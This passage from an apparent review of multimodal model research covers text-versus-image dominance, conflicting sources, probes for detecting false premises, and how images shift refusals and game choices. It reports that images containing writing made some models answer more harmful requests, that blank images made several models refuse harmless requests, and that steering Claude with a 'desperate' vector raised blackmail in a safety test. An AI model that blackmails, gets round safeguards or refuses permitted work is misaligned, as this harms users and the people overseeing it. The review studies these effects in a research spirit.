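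To test whether redundant tokens cause the imbalance, the researchers repeated the non-text tokens five or ten times and left the text unchanged. With ten copies, the late-layer MDI rose from 1.16 to 8.70 for speech, from 3.52 to 16.25 for time series and from 0.20 to 1.35 for graphs. They take this as evidence that redundant tokens dilute attention. But if the non-text input had kept the same total attention, spread over ten times as many tokens, the MDI would have risen tenfold. It rose 7.5-fold, 4.6-fold and 6.8-fold, so the non-text input as a whole gained attention relative to the text, even though the index moved towards text dominance.

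### Why attention is not influence

A high attention weight does not prove that a token matters to the answer, because a token with a small value vector contributes little despite the weight. Attention to text can also carry image information that the text tokens took in at earlier layers.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their indices do not measure causal importance, and two of their experiments illustrate the difference. In the first, they sorted exam questions with images by the MDI of LLaVA-1.5-7B and then removed the images. Accuracy fell from 30% to 10% among the fifth of questions with the highest MDI and rose from 15% to 20% among the fifth with the lowest. They infer that the model neglects images most when it needs them most. But removing the images changed accuracy most where text dominance, as measured by the index, was strongest. All the accuracies are multiples of 5%, so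 the groups may have been small.

In the second experiment, the researchers removed 90% of the image tokens. When they kept the tokens that the image encoder's own attention marked as important, the late-layer MDI fell from 15.6 to 3.46 and accuracy stayed about the same (33.7%, compared with 33.2% before). When they chose the tokens at random, the MDI fell almost equally, to 3.49, but accuracy dropped to 30.3%. A lower MDI therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model makes better use of the image. The experiment does show that most image tokens were unnecessary for these questions.

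### The same passage as text and as an image

To test influence directly, researchers can give a model the same information in two forms and compare the answers. Lee and colleagues did this with passages that contradicted the answers a model consistently gave without help. Some passages came from ConflictQA, a dataset in which a language model wrote each one from scratch. Others came from NQ-Swap, which takes real passages and replaces the name that answers the question.

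On each dataset, nine of the 13 models adopted the passage's answer more often when the passage was an image than when it was text. The difference was large in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the reported scores imply that the model followed about 53% of ConflictQA passages as images and 21% as text. For GPT-5.4, the difference on the same dataset was 11 points. In most of the open models it was under four points, too small to show a strong preference. The two LLaVA models followed text more often, the smaller one by 16 points on ConflictQA and 29 on NQ-Swap.

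To check whether such differences arose because the models misread the images, Lee and colleagues asked three models to transcribe the images. They compared the results with the original passages using ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words match in order, where 100 is a perfect match. All scores were above 98, and those for the smaller LLaVA model were above 99, so poor reading is unlikely to explain that model's preference for text.

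The check does not cover the closed models, which showed the strongest preference for images. A model can also score high and still misread the single name that is the main difference between an NQ-Swap passage and the original. However, misreading can't easily explain why Claude followed images *more* often, since a passage it couldn't read would have given it no reason to change its answer.

How an image is prepared can strongly affect which input a model follows. By default, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed images slightly more often than text on NQ-Swap, with a normalised gap of +9.7. When Lee and colleagues divided the images into 336 × 336 pixel views, as LLaVA does, the gap became −37.2 in favour of text, close to the LLaVA model's −34.9. The weights had not changed, so training alone doesn't fix a model's preference. But the transcription scores are for the original images, and Qwen may have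 read the divided ones less accurately. Resizing LLaVA's images by Qwen's rule only moved its gap from −34.9 to −30.9.

The results changed again when a model received a text and an image that supported two different answers, both of which contradicted its own. On ConflictQA, reversing the order of the two sources reversed the overall preference in eight of the 13 models. InternVL3-8B had a gap of −93 when the image came first and +59 when the text came first. The later source won in seven of those eight models, although Lee and colleagues call the preferred modality essentially arbitrary. Regardless of order, the LLaVA models preferred text and Claude preferred images. The paper's tables are inconsistent on a few of these results, so the counts are approximate, but all the tables show the large reversals in InternVL3-8B and the Qwen models.

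An image can also stand out because the other sources are text. In another experiment, models had to answer a question using one useful passage placed among nine irrelevant ones. When the useful passage was in the middle, showing it as an image raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 6.6 ROUGE-L points. The irrelevant passages were always text, so the gain may come from the contrast between the image and the surrounding text. Showing a random irrelevant passage as an image would test this.

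### Stored knowledge and the timing of recognition

In many conflicts, the strongest competitor to the text is not the image but what the model learned in training. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models a false written statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. They then presented the tower either by name or in a photograph and asked where it was. The false statement was always text, and only the way of presenting the tower changed. (Lee and colleagues had instead changed the form of the false passage.)

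The study tested seven open models on celebrities, buildings and artworks, and kept only the cases in which the model could identify the picture and state the fact. The table shows how often models gave the answer stored in their weights instead of the false one.

| Model | Question | Subject named | Subject pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Country of a building | 2% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Artist of a work | 4% | 52% |
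| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Birth year of a celebrity | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Country of a building | 35% | 56% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Artist of a work | 26% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Artist of a work | 13% | 7% |

When given a picture, most models relied more on stored knowledge and less on the written statement, at least for some kinds of fact. This is the opposite of what text dominance would predict. The difference disappeared in Gemma-3-27B but not in the larger Qwen model, so model size does not explain it.

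Paraselli and colleagues traced the effect in the smallest model of each family, using the three question types with the largest differences. Earlier research on text had found that MLPs (small networks that process each token separately) in early and middle layers add stored facts to the tokens that name a subject, and that attention then carries the relevant fact to the end of the prompt, where the answer forms.

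They measured the preference for stored knowledge as

$$M=\log P(\text{stored answer})-\log P(\text{answer in the context})$$

If the stored answer has a probability of 0.6 and the false answer 0.3, $M$ is log 2, or about 0.69. They disabled the MLPs on the subject's tokens in five neighbouring layers at a time. $M$ fell sharply when the subject was pictured, so these MLPs had been promoting the stored answer. It changed much less when the subject was named. The most important layers were early ones in Qwen and Gemma, and roughly layers 9 to 14 in Ministral.

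Named subjects might depend less on these MLPs because the stored facts about them are weaker, or because the false statement suppresses those facts. To find out, Paraselli and colleagues stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement. For named subjects, the models shifted strongly towards the stored answer. Most of this shift vanished when they also reset the MLPs' outputs to their values from a normal run. Attention to the false statement therefore affects the answer largely by changing the MLPs' outputs. For pictured subjects, blocking attention had only a small effect, which suggests little suppression.

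They argue that the model takes longer to recognise a picture than a written name. The words "Eiffel Tower" match the same words in the false statement almost immediately, but the image tokens need several layers before their representation of the tower matches its name, and by then the MLPs have already added the stored fact.

To test this account of the timing, the researchers ran each model without the false statement and saved the image tokens' hidden states from a late layer. They then inserted these states at the first layer of a run that included the false statement, so the image began in a form that normally appears only after many layers. In all three models, the rate of stored answers fell close to the rate for named subjects. In Ministral, this happened only with states from later layers, some of which also produced more unrelated answers.

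The experiment supports the account, but it changes two things at once, because late hidden states have had more processing and also resemble text more closely. A further test suggests that the match between the two references to the subject matters more than how quickly the model recognises it. Paraselli and colleagues replaced the name in the false statement with a picture, so that it read "the entity pictured is located in Tokyo". Models then gave fewer stored answers for pictured subjects and more for named ones. If slow recognition were enough to stop the false statement from suppressing the stored answer, adding a second picture should not have reduced stored answers for pictured subjects. The reduction was smaller when the two pictures showed the same subject but were not identical, perhaps because identical pictures can match early without either being linked to a name.

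Asking the models to identify the subject and reason before answering did not reliably close the gap. It remained at 27 points in Qwen and 31 in Ministral. In Gemma-3-12B it fell from 27 to 16, but mainly because the model gave more stored answers for named subjects.

### False captions and swapped soundtracks

Conflicts between sound, video and text show an order of preference more clearly, at least in older models. For *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) collected 658 short videos with a visible sound source, then made a second version of each with a soundtrack from another video. They asked four models, in separate questions, what was visible and what was audible.

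Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and PandaGPT still identified the visible object about as well as before but named the sound correctly in only 1 to 4% of cases, as they would if they almost always named what was visible. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2 became less accurate on both questions, so each input affected their answers about the other. When Chen and colleagues replaced the sound with silence but still asked about it, Gemini gave the expected answer 59% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 47%, evidently by guessing from the picture.

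Adding a false caption, such as "Vehicle" for a video without one, made all four models less accurate. For Qwen2.5-Omni and PandaGPT, it lowered accuracy more than the swapped soundtrack did. This is better evidence of text's influence than attention weights, because the caption changed the answers. However, a caption gives an answer in a word or two, while the model has to interpret a soundtrack. The model may also treat the caption as information from the user that it should accept. Even 10,000 random text tokens, which contained no information about the video, lowered accuracy by roughly 15 to 20% in the three models that could process them. Part of the accuracy loss from added text may therefore be due to distraction.

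### Detecting a conflict without acting on it

A model that accepts a false claim may have missed the conflict, or its hidden states may contain evidence of the conflict that does not affect the answer. Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, tried to tell these cases apart using 500 film clips of one to five minutes. One clip shows a man in a maroon polo shirt. The normal question mentions the maroon shirt and asks the colour of a woman's dress, while the misleading version asks the same thing but calls the shirt blue. Other questions contained a false detail about the sound. Every question had four ordinary answer options and two for reporting an error in the question, one for visual details and one for audio.

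The researchers tested eight open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The probe columns show how accurately probes separated true from false questions after the researchers removed the part of the hidden states that the question's wording alone could predict.

| Model | Correct, true visual question | Rejected, false visual detail | Probe, vision | Rejected, false audio detail | Probe, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
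| OmniVinci | 75% | 7% | 79% | 0% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64% | 16% | 78% | 1% | 67% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 57% | 9% | 79% | 7% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 41% | 73% | 80% | 24% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 94% | – | 49% | – |

Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16% of the false visual details and 7% of the false audio details. Four never rejected a false audio detail when the options were in their usual order. Shuffling the options raised some of these rates but did not solve the problem. Prompts that warned of a false detail or asked directly whether the question was accurate did not solve it either. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini rejected far more false questions but answered fewer true questions correctly.

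Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models encode the conflict but fail to act on it. For vision, the evidence is fairly good. A classifier that used only the words of the question reached 73%, and the probes beat it by 3 to 7 points in every model except Baichuan-Omni-1.5, whose probe was almost perfect at the second layer. That is suspiciously early, and the researchers excluded the model from some comparisons.

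The evidence for audio is weak. The text-only classifier reached 71%, more than any of the same seven probes did after the wording was removed. The probes' data also contained twice as many true questions as false ones, so if the reported accuracy is unweighted, always predicting "true" would be right 67% of the time. The lower rejection rates for audio may therefore reflect poorer detection as well as a failure to act. The audio details were also more abstract, such as a style of music instead of a colour, and so harder to check.

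A probe may distinguish true questions from false ones without identifying the false detail. To test whether such a signal was still useful, Nguyen and colleagues used a second, slightly larger probe to raise the scores of the two rejection options whenever it indicated a false question. Across the eight open models, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false questions) rose from 38% to 53%, but accuracy on true questions fell in seven of them. When the researchers limited this drop to at most three points, the average gain in balanced accuracy was 9.9 points.

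The improvement means the hidden states contain information that could lead to better answers. It is weaker evidence that the model itself had detected a conflict, because the probe learned the difference from labelled examples and could also use clues in the wording. Adjusting the answers in the same way with a text-only classifier would show how much of the gain requires the film.

Having both video and sound sometimes made false details harder to detect. Removing the soundtrack raised three models' rejection of false visual details by 5 to 6 points. Removing the video raised Qwen3-Omni's rejection of false audio details by 14 points, which fits the preference for video over sound that Chen and colleagues found in two older models. But in MiniCPM-o, removing either input made detection worse.

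### Competing explanations

Token redundancy explains the attention indices better than it explains which input wins. Dividing the same attention among more tokens lowers the average per token even if the input loses no influence. Removing redundant image tokens greatly lowered the MDI of LLaVA-1.5 but hardly changed its accuracy. To test whether redundancy affects which input wins, researchers would have to vary the number of image tokens while keeping the image readable, and record how often models followed the image when the inputs conflicted.

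Text-heavy training is a plausible cause, since adapted models start from language models already trained on large amounts of text. But most models followed passages slightly more often when the passages were given as images, which would be unexpected if this training caused a general preference for text. Further training can change the preference. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,620 examples with conflicts, and its gap in favour of images when the text came first fell from 74 to 52. When the image came first, the model favoured text, and the gap barely changed, from −69 to −67. None of these experiments varied the amount of text in the original training, so they can't show how much it contributes.

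The explanation that visual information arrives late has the strongest causal support, because Paraselli and colleagues changed both the suspected components and the timing and observed the expected effects. Their account applies when a model has to connect a picture with a name before it can use a written claim. It does not easily extend to passages shown as images. If the content of such a passage arrived too late to suppress stored knowledge, models should follow it less often than plain text. The LLaVA models do, but Claude and GPT-5.4 follow it more often.

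Models can detect a conflict and still fail to act on it, which shows where information is lost but not why. The speech models discussed earlier also held information about tone of voice that their answers rarely reflected. One possible reason is that models register the conflict only in their later layers, which leaves little room to change the answer. Another is that they learned mostly from questions whose assumptions were true, and so learned to answer instead of objecting. This second explanation would also apply to text, so researchers could test it by replacing each film clip with an accurate written description and asking the same questions with false assumptions. If models still accepted that a shirt was blue after reading that it was maroon, the problem would lie in how they treat questions, not in how they process video.

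## How an image shifts refusals and choices

An image can supply a fact, such as the colour of a shirt. It can also change a model's general behaviour, such as how readily it refuses a request or cooperates with another player, even when nothing in the image is relevant to the decision.

### A shift towards the safe side

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests largely from text, and some models adapted to accept images refuse less reliably when a request includes one. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B.

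Researchers collected harmful and harmless requests with related images, and made a text version of each by replacing the image with a caption. To estimate where the models separate safe from unsafe requests, they trained a probe on the last token's hidden state for the text versions. In the middle layers, the probe was about 90% accurate on new text requests but only about 60% accurate on the image versions. It labelled about 70% of the harmful image versions as safe, along with 95% of the harmless ones.

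A probe trained on the image versions themselves reached only about 65%. It should have worked as well as the text probe if every image had moved the hidden states by the same amount. The images therefore moved requests across the boundary and also made harmful and harmless ones harder to tell apart.

To isolate the movement that matters for safety, the researchers computed two vectors at each layer. The safety direction $s$ runs from the average harmful text request to the average harmless one. The image's shift $m$ is the difference between the hidden states for the image version and the caption version of one request:

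$$s=\bar h_{\text{harmless text}}-\bar h_{\text{harmful text}},\qquad m=h_{\text{image}}-h_{\text{caption}}$$

The part of $m$ that lies along $s$ is the safety-relevant shift. The rest, at right angles to $s$, should hold the visual content and anything else specific to images. The correction subtracts only the safety-relevant part:

$$h_{\text{corrected}}=h_{\text{image}}-\frac{m\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

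Suppose $s$ is (1, 0), and a harmful request has the state (−2, 1) in its caption version and (1, 4) in its image version. The shift is (3, 3), of which (3, 0) is safety-relevant. Subtracting that part from the image version's state gives the corrected state (−2, 4), which has the first coordinate of the caption version and the second of the image version.

For harmful requests that the models answered, the average shift had a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with the safety direction, compared with less than 0.2 for those they refused. Even a blank image moved the hidden states somewhat towards the safe side, which Zou and colleagues take as evidence that adding an image has an effect regardless of what it shows.

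### What the correction restores

The researchers tested the correction on five open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They counted a harmful request as answered if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 49% of the requests as text and 69% with images that contained writing. The correction reduced the latter rate to 40%. Scores on ordinary image questions hardly changed (30.5 before and 30.4 after on one benchmark), and false alarms on harmless requests rose by at most 1.6 points. An existing defence that converts the image into text reduced the rate almost as much, to 43%, but lowered the score on the same benchmark to 25.4. The part of the shift that the correction leaves in place therefore seems to carry visual detail.

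It is less clear that the correction removes a distortion. Taking the dot product of the corrected state with $s$ gives

$$h_{\text{corrected}}\cdot s=h_{\text{image}}\cdot s-m\cdot s=h_{\text{caption}}\cdot s$$

so the corrected state has exactly the caption version's position on the safety direction. In effect, the method runs the model on a description of the image and copies that position into the run with the image. The model writes this description with the request in view, so it may state the harm more explicitly than the image does. That would also explain why the corrected model answered fewer harmful requests than it did in plain text, which simply undoing the image's effect would not predict.

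The captions make this one of the few studies to compare images with roughly equivalent text. It found a difference in the hidden states, but the difference in behaviour depended on the kind of image. With generated pictures that contained no writing, three of the five models answered slightly fewer harmful requests than with text, and the other two answered slightly more. The large increases in harmful requests answered came from images with writing in them, so the results don't show that pictures in general make these models less cautious.

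### Blank images that make models stricter

Later work found that an image can also push a model towards refusal. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added the same blank image to 100 harmless but risky-sounding requests about deception and harassment. The table shows how many of these the models refused.

| Model | No image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
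| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 4% | 2% |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model tested without an added filter, refusals rose by 28 to 32 points in each of three runs, so the effect doesn't require a filter on a company's servers. On plainly neutral requests, refusals rose by at most two points in three of the four closed models.

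The blank image had opposite effects on different models' responses to harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave harmful answers to 18% of one set of requests without an image and to none with the blank image. On another set, the blank image raised Pixtral-12B's rate of harmful answers from 48% to 81%. LLaVA-1.5-7B also became less cautious, consistent with Zou and colleagues' findings for the same model.

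In Qwen3-VL-8B, a blank image affects refusal more than the same amount of text. A blank image has no content to put into words, so the fairest text equivalent is irrelevant text of the same length. Zhang and colleagues compared blank images of three sizes with neutral filler sentences that took about as many tokens. The model refused 54% of the requests with nothing added, 73%, 76% and 86% with the images, and 47%, 50% and 54% with the filler.

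In some models, the effect may not come from visual processing. A blank image had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model refused 40% of the requests instead of 14% when a system message mentioned an attached file that did not exist. An instruction to respond to the text accounted for 10 of those 26 percentage points. In Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size, a difference that is hard to justify as a response to risk. The study measured only outputs, so it can't show whether the hidden states moved along a safety direction.

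Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, found much smaller changes on openly harmful requests. In seven of ten open models, adding a blank image changed the refusal rate by less than four points. Of the other three, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V-9B refused less often, and Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often (96%, up from 86%). The researchers chose requests that models usually refuse as text, which left little room for an increase. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate rose from 97.0% to 98.5%. This small rise is compatible with the 30-point rise on borderline requests if an image moves the model's threshold for refusing, because openly harmful requests are well beyond the threshold with or without the image.

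The content of the image could matter too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests when they came with an ordinary photograph but 77% when they came with a harmful image. Adding a harmful image to a harmless request raised the refusal rate in all ten models, from 6% to 42% in Qwen3-VL-2B but only from 1% to 4% in GLM-4.1V-9B. No condition described the image in words, so these results don't show whether images have a stronger effect than text.

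Li and colleagues searched each model for individual neurons (single entries in a layer's activations) that cause refusals. Using harmful text, they found 48 to 130 neurons per model. Setting these to their average values on harmless text lowered refusal of openly harmful requests by an average of 43 points. Using harmful images, they found at most nine neurons per model, and changing those had almost no effect on refusal of the same requests. They also argue that safety information about text lies in about five directions, and safety information about images in at least 50. The evidence for the figure of five is weak. Removing five text directions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusal by only 5 points, compared with 1 for random directions, and an effect that small can level off early for many reasons.

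### Positions on a refusal direction

Other researchers measure such effects along a refusal direction, which usually runs from the average hidden state for harmless text to the average for harmful text. This is the reverse of the safety direction above. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), both safe and unsafe images lay towards the refusal end, the opposite of the 2025 result. The two groups separated, with unsafe images towards refusal and safe ones towards acceptance, only after the researchers subtracted the component that images share. An image's raw position can therefore reflect a fixed offset between modalities rather than the image's content.

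Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, used a refusal direction to study safety training. Their requests asked a model to mark a person or object in an image with a point or box. Models often complied with harmful requests of this kind even when they refused the same question in words. The researchers fine-tuned two open models to refuse, leaving the image encoder and projector unchanged, and measured each request's position as

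$$P(h)=\frac{(h-\mu_0)\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|^2}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the average hidden states for harmless and harmful text. A position of 0 matches the harmless average and 1 the harmful one. The table gives averages over the upper layers and over several sets of requests.

| Model | Harmful: position | Harmful: refused | Benign: position | Benign: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
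| VisionReasoner-7B, before | 0.08 | 3% | 0.04 | 1% |
| VisionReasoner-7B, after | 0.49 | 93% | 0.11 | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 0.23 | 10% | 0.15 | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after | 0.56 | 86% | 0.25 | 3% |

Training moved harmful requests much further towards refusal than benign ones. A request's absolute position is a poor guide to whether the model will refuse it. Benign requests in the trained Qwen model lay slightly closer to refusal than harmful ones had before training, yet the model refused them less often. The gap between harmful and benign requests is more informative, and it grew from 0.08 to 0.31. The benign requests resembled the training data, and on a separate set of harmless image questions the same model's refusals rose from 15% to 25%. Every request included an image, so the study shows how training changes the handling of such requests but doesn't compare images with text.

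Model families also differ in how clearly refusal appears in their hidden states. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three open models harmless questions about images, with either a normal instruction or one to decline whenever the answer was uncertain or not visible. On one dataset, the cautious instruction made Qwen3-VL-8B decline 32% of questions, LLaVA-1.6-7B 13% and Phi-3-Vision 44%. They computed a refusal direction from the difference between the hidden states for declined and answered questions at the first generated token. The two groups separated strongly along this direction in Qwen3-VL, moderately in LLaVA-1.6 and hardly at all in Phi-3-Vision. Wording may explain some of the difference between models. Refusals often begin with the same few words, so the direction may partly encode the first word of the answer, and the groups would then separate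 more clearly in a model that phrases its refusals more uniformly.

Subtracting the direction made the models answer more often, which Gupta and Chakraborty take as evidence that the models had seen the answer and withheld it. On the first dataset, Qwen3-VL's correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and its wrong ones from 5% to 10%, which supports their interpretation. On a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, correct answers rose from 41% to 68%, but wrong ones rose from 3% to 33%. The additional answers were wrong about as often as they were right, as they would be if the model had guessed. The study varied only the instruction, so it too does not compare an image with text.

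The two refusal directions also measure different things. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) distinguishes refusing a harmful request from declining a harmless question that the image can't answer. Shayegani and colleagues derived their direction from harmful text, while Gupta and Chakraborty derived theirs from harmless questions, so a model could score high on one and low on the other.

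### Kind and selfish images in a game

Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests. *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tested whether irrelevant images also change a model's choice in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each loses $1, and if both defect, each loses $3. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses $5. The instructions described a repeated game, but every trial was a first move.

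Each trial included one of about 60 generated images, half showing a kind and helpful person and half a selfish and aggressive one. Six models played 200 rounds with each image. Ong reports the effect size as Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical variation between images:

$$d=\frac{\bar x_{\text{selfish}}-\bar x_{\text{kind}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{selfish}}^2+\sigma_{\text{kind}}^2)/2}}$$

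The reported values are about 1.4 times what this standard formula gives for the published averages and standard deviations, so the table shows both sets.

| Model | Defections, kind images | Defections, selfish images | Reported $d$ | Recalculated $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.6 | 76.8 | 1.97 | 1.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.2 | 13.9 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.31 | 0.93 |
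| Pixtral-12B | 126.3 | 146.5 | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 183.4 | 193.5 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 158.8 | 158.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Five of the six models defected more often after selfish images. Because $d$ depends on how similar the effects of different images were as well as on their size, it can be large even when behaviour changes little. GPT-4o has a higher $d$ than Pixtral, but its defections rose by fewer than 3 in 200 rounds, while Pixtral's rose by 20.

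Llama-3.2 showed no difference between kind and selfish images. It injects image features through cross-attention, while Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral place image tokens in the text sequence. This design may explain the result, but one model isn't enough evidence to establish that.

Some models' choices changed whether the image was selfish or kind. Pixtral defected in 74 of 200 rounds without an image and in at least 126 on average with either type, so adding an image had a larger effect than changing what it showed. Llama's defections fell from 172 to 159 with both types. Qwen defected in 80 rounds without an image, about as often with selfish images, and less often with kind ones. There was no blank-image condition, so we can't tell how much of these changes came from the images' content.

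When told to ignore the image, only GPT-4o showed a clearly smaller difference between its choices with kind and selfish images. Asking for step-by-step reasoning nearly removed this difference in Qwen and Pixtral, but both models then defected more often with either type of image.

Colour had a much stronger effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Ong showed models an image of a table of possible losses, with mutual cooperation in green and mutual defection in red, or the reverse. Gemini cooperated in 620 of 1,000 rounds when cooperation was green and in 36 when it was red. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.2 showed no significant difference. The experiment used a single pair of images, so the difference may have come from Gemini misreading one of them.

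Ong did not include equivalent text in either experiment, so the results show that images can change these choices, but not whether they do so more strongly than words. The image generators used short prompts such as "a person being kind and helpful". Placing those prompts before the game, in trials without an image, would provide a first comparison between images and text.

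## Emotion-related states produced by images and sound

In Ong's experiment, pictures of selfish people made several models defect more often in an unrelated game. Such a picture might put a model into a state that works like a mood and affects whatever it does next, or it might just add information about an unpleasant person. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measuring emotion in hidden states, and the usual method for doing so comes from research on text.

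### Building an emotion vector

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published an influential study of emotion in the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), they collected short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions and recorded the model's hidden states as it processed them. For each emotion, such as fear, they averaged the hidden states over its stories and subtracted the average over the stories about all the other emotions. The resulting direction distinguishes that emotion from the others and leaves out what all the stories share.

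Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, applied a version of this procedure to images. It also removes variation that has nothing to do with emotion:

$$d_e=\mu_e-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{e'}\mu_{e'},\qquad v_e=\frac{d_e-d_e\,UU^{\top}}{\|d_e-d_e\,UU^{\top}\|}$$

Here $\mu_e$ is the average hidden state for one of six emotions, and $U$ contains the main directions along which neutral examples differ. Suppose the average for fear is (3, 2, 5) and the average over all six emotions is (1, 1, 5). The difference is (2, 1, 0). If neutral examples vary mainly along the second coordinate, removing that coordinate leaves (2, 0, 0), and scaling to length 1 gives the emotion vector (1, 0, 0).

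The 171 emotion vectors in Claude varied most along one direction, and their positions on it had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant each emotion is). *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering with the vector for "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail in a safety test from 22% to 72%. But steering with "happy" and steering with "sad" both lowered the rate, so valence alone doesn't explain the effect.

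Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude used the same vectors for the assistant's emotions, the user's and those of fictional characters. They interpret their results as evidence that the model represents emotion concepts and that these influence its behaviour, not that it feels emotions as people do. Since the vectors are shared, a picture of a frightened man could activate the fear vector simply because the man is frightened.

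### Vectors from stories, faces and scenes

Xing and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B on six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They built separate vectors from seven sources: three sets of generated stories, two collections of photographed faces, a set of generated portraits, and a set of generated scenes with an emotional atmosphere. They took hidden states from about two-thirds of the way through the model and averaged them from the fiftieth token onwards for stories and over all image tokens for pictures. The stories rarely contained the emotion word itself (fewer than 1% did in the two sets that the researchers generated), so the vectors do not merely detect a word.

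Within each model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. That is well above chance, since the cosine similarity of two random 4,096-dimensional vectors is typically within about 0.02 of zero. But even at 0.31, only about a tenth of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

The relations between emotions were better preserved across text and images than the individual directions were. Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation to align the text and image vectors for five emotions, then applied it to the sixth. For three of the four image sources, this raised the cosine between the sixth emotion's text and image vectors to between 0.29 and 0.53, and every result exceeded a threshold obtained by shuffling the emotion labels. These sources included the scenes, so the match does not depend on facial expressions. The match was much weaker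 for the face collection RAF-DB, where only four of nine comparisons with text passed the threshold.

The vectors from RAF-DB placed disgust closer to happiness, and fear closer to anger, than the vectors from the other sources did. The choice of pictures can therefore change the relations between emotions within a single modality. Xing and colleagues ranked all pairs of emotions by distance and found that the rankings agreed more closely across models given the same source (a median correlation of 0.95) than across sources in the same model (0.66). Some of the difference between text and images may come from the particular stories and pictures rather than from the modality. They also report a median CKA of 0.99 between models, but with only six vectors of 4,096 numbers each, random data would score about as high.

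### What the vectors change

Text and image vectors had similar effects when used for steering, despite their low cosine similarity. Xing and colleagues showed a model a face, added an emotion vector to every image token and asked, "How does this person feel?" The added vector was half as long as the average hidden state. They measured the change in the log-probability of the injected emotion's name. An increase of 4.96 multiplies the probability by about 140. The table shows results for vectors derived from faces.

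| Vector added in Qwen3-VL | Change for the injected emotion |
|---|---|
| Its own | +4.96 |
| Ministral-3's, unaltered | about 0 |
| Ministral-3's, rotated to fit using ordinary photographs | +3.33 |
| Ministral-3's, rotated to fit using neutral faces | +4.11 |
| Random direction of the same length | about 0 |

Adding an emotion vector made the competing emotions less likely, by 1.43 on average with Qwen3-VL's own vectors, and subtracting one reversed the pattern. Directions at right angles to the emotion vectors had almost no effect. On RAF-DB faces, steering changed the emotion Qwen3-VL named in 47% of pictures but the gender in only 2%, so it didn't simply disrupt face processing. These results fit those of Deng and colleagues, who had more success steering with vectors for emotions than for any other kind of concept.

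Two vectors can have similar effects despite a low cosine similarity if only part of each affects the answer. Xing and colleagues built a shared emotion space by aligning the vectors of all three models and averaging over models and sources. They then split Qwen3-VL's vectors into the part inside this space and the part outside it. The part inside steered the model slightly better than the whole vector did, and the part outside had very little effect. Much of the difference between text and image vectors therefore probably doesn't affect the answer.

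Xing and colleagues also removed the directions spanned by the six emotion vectors, to check whether the model normally uses them. This impaired emotion recognition substantially more than removing the same number of random directions, which suggests that the model does use the emotion directions. However, the random baseline is lenient, because six vectors centred on their average span at most five dimensions, and five random dimensions out of 4,096 contain hardly any information about a face. Removing five directions that encode age or hairstyle would be a stricter control.

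All these tests concern how the model interprets a picture. When asked about the person shown, the model with an injected anger vector described the person as angry and pointed to visual details that supported this. Steering towards anger or fear also moved a related judgement towards "dangerous", while steering towards happiness moved it towards "safe". These effects do not amount to a mood, which would have to affect how the model handles matters unrelated to the picture. The speech models discussed earlier encode a speaker's tone of voice in their hidden states, but this does not amount to a mood either.

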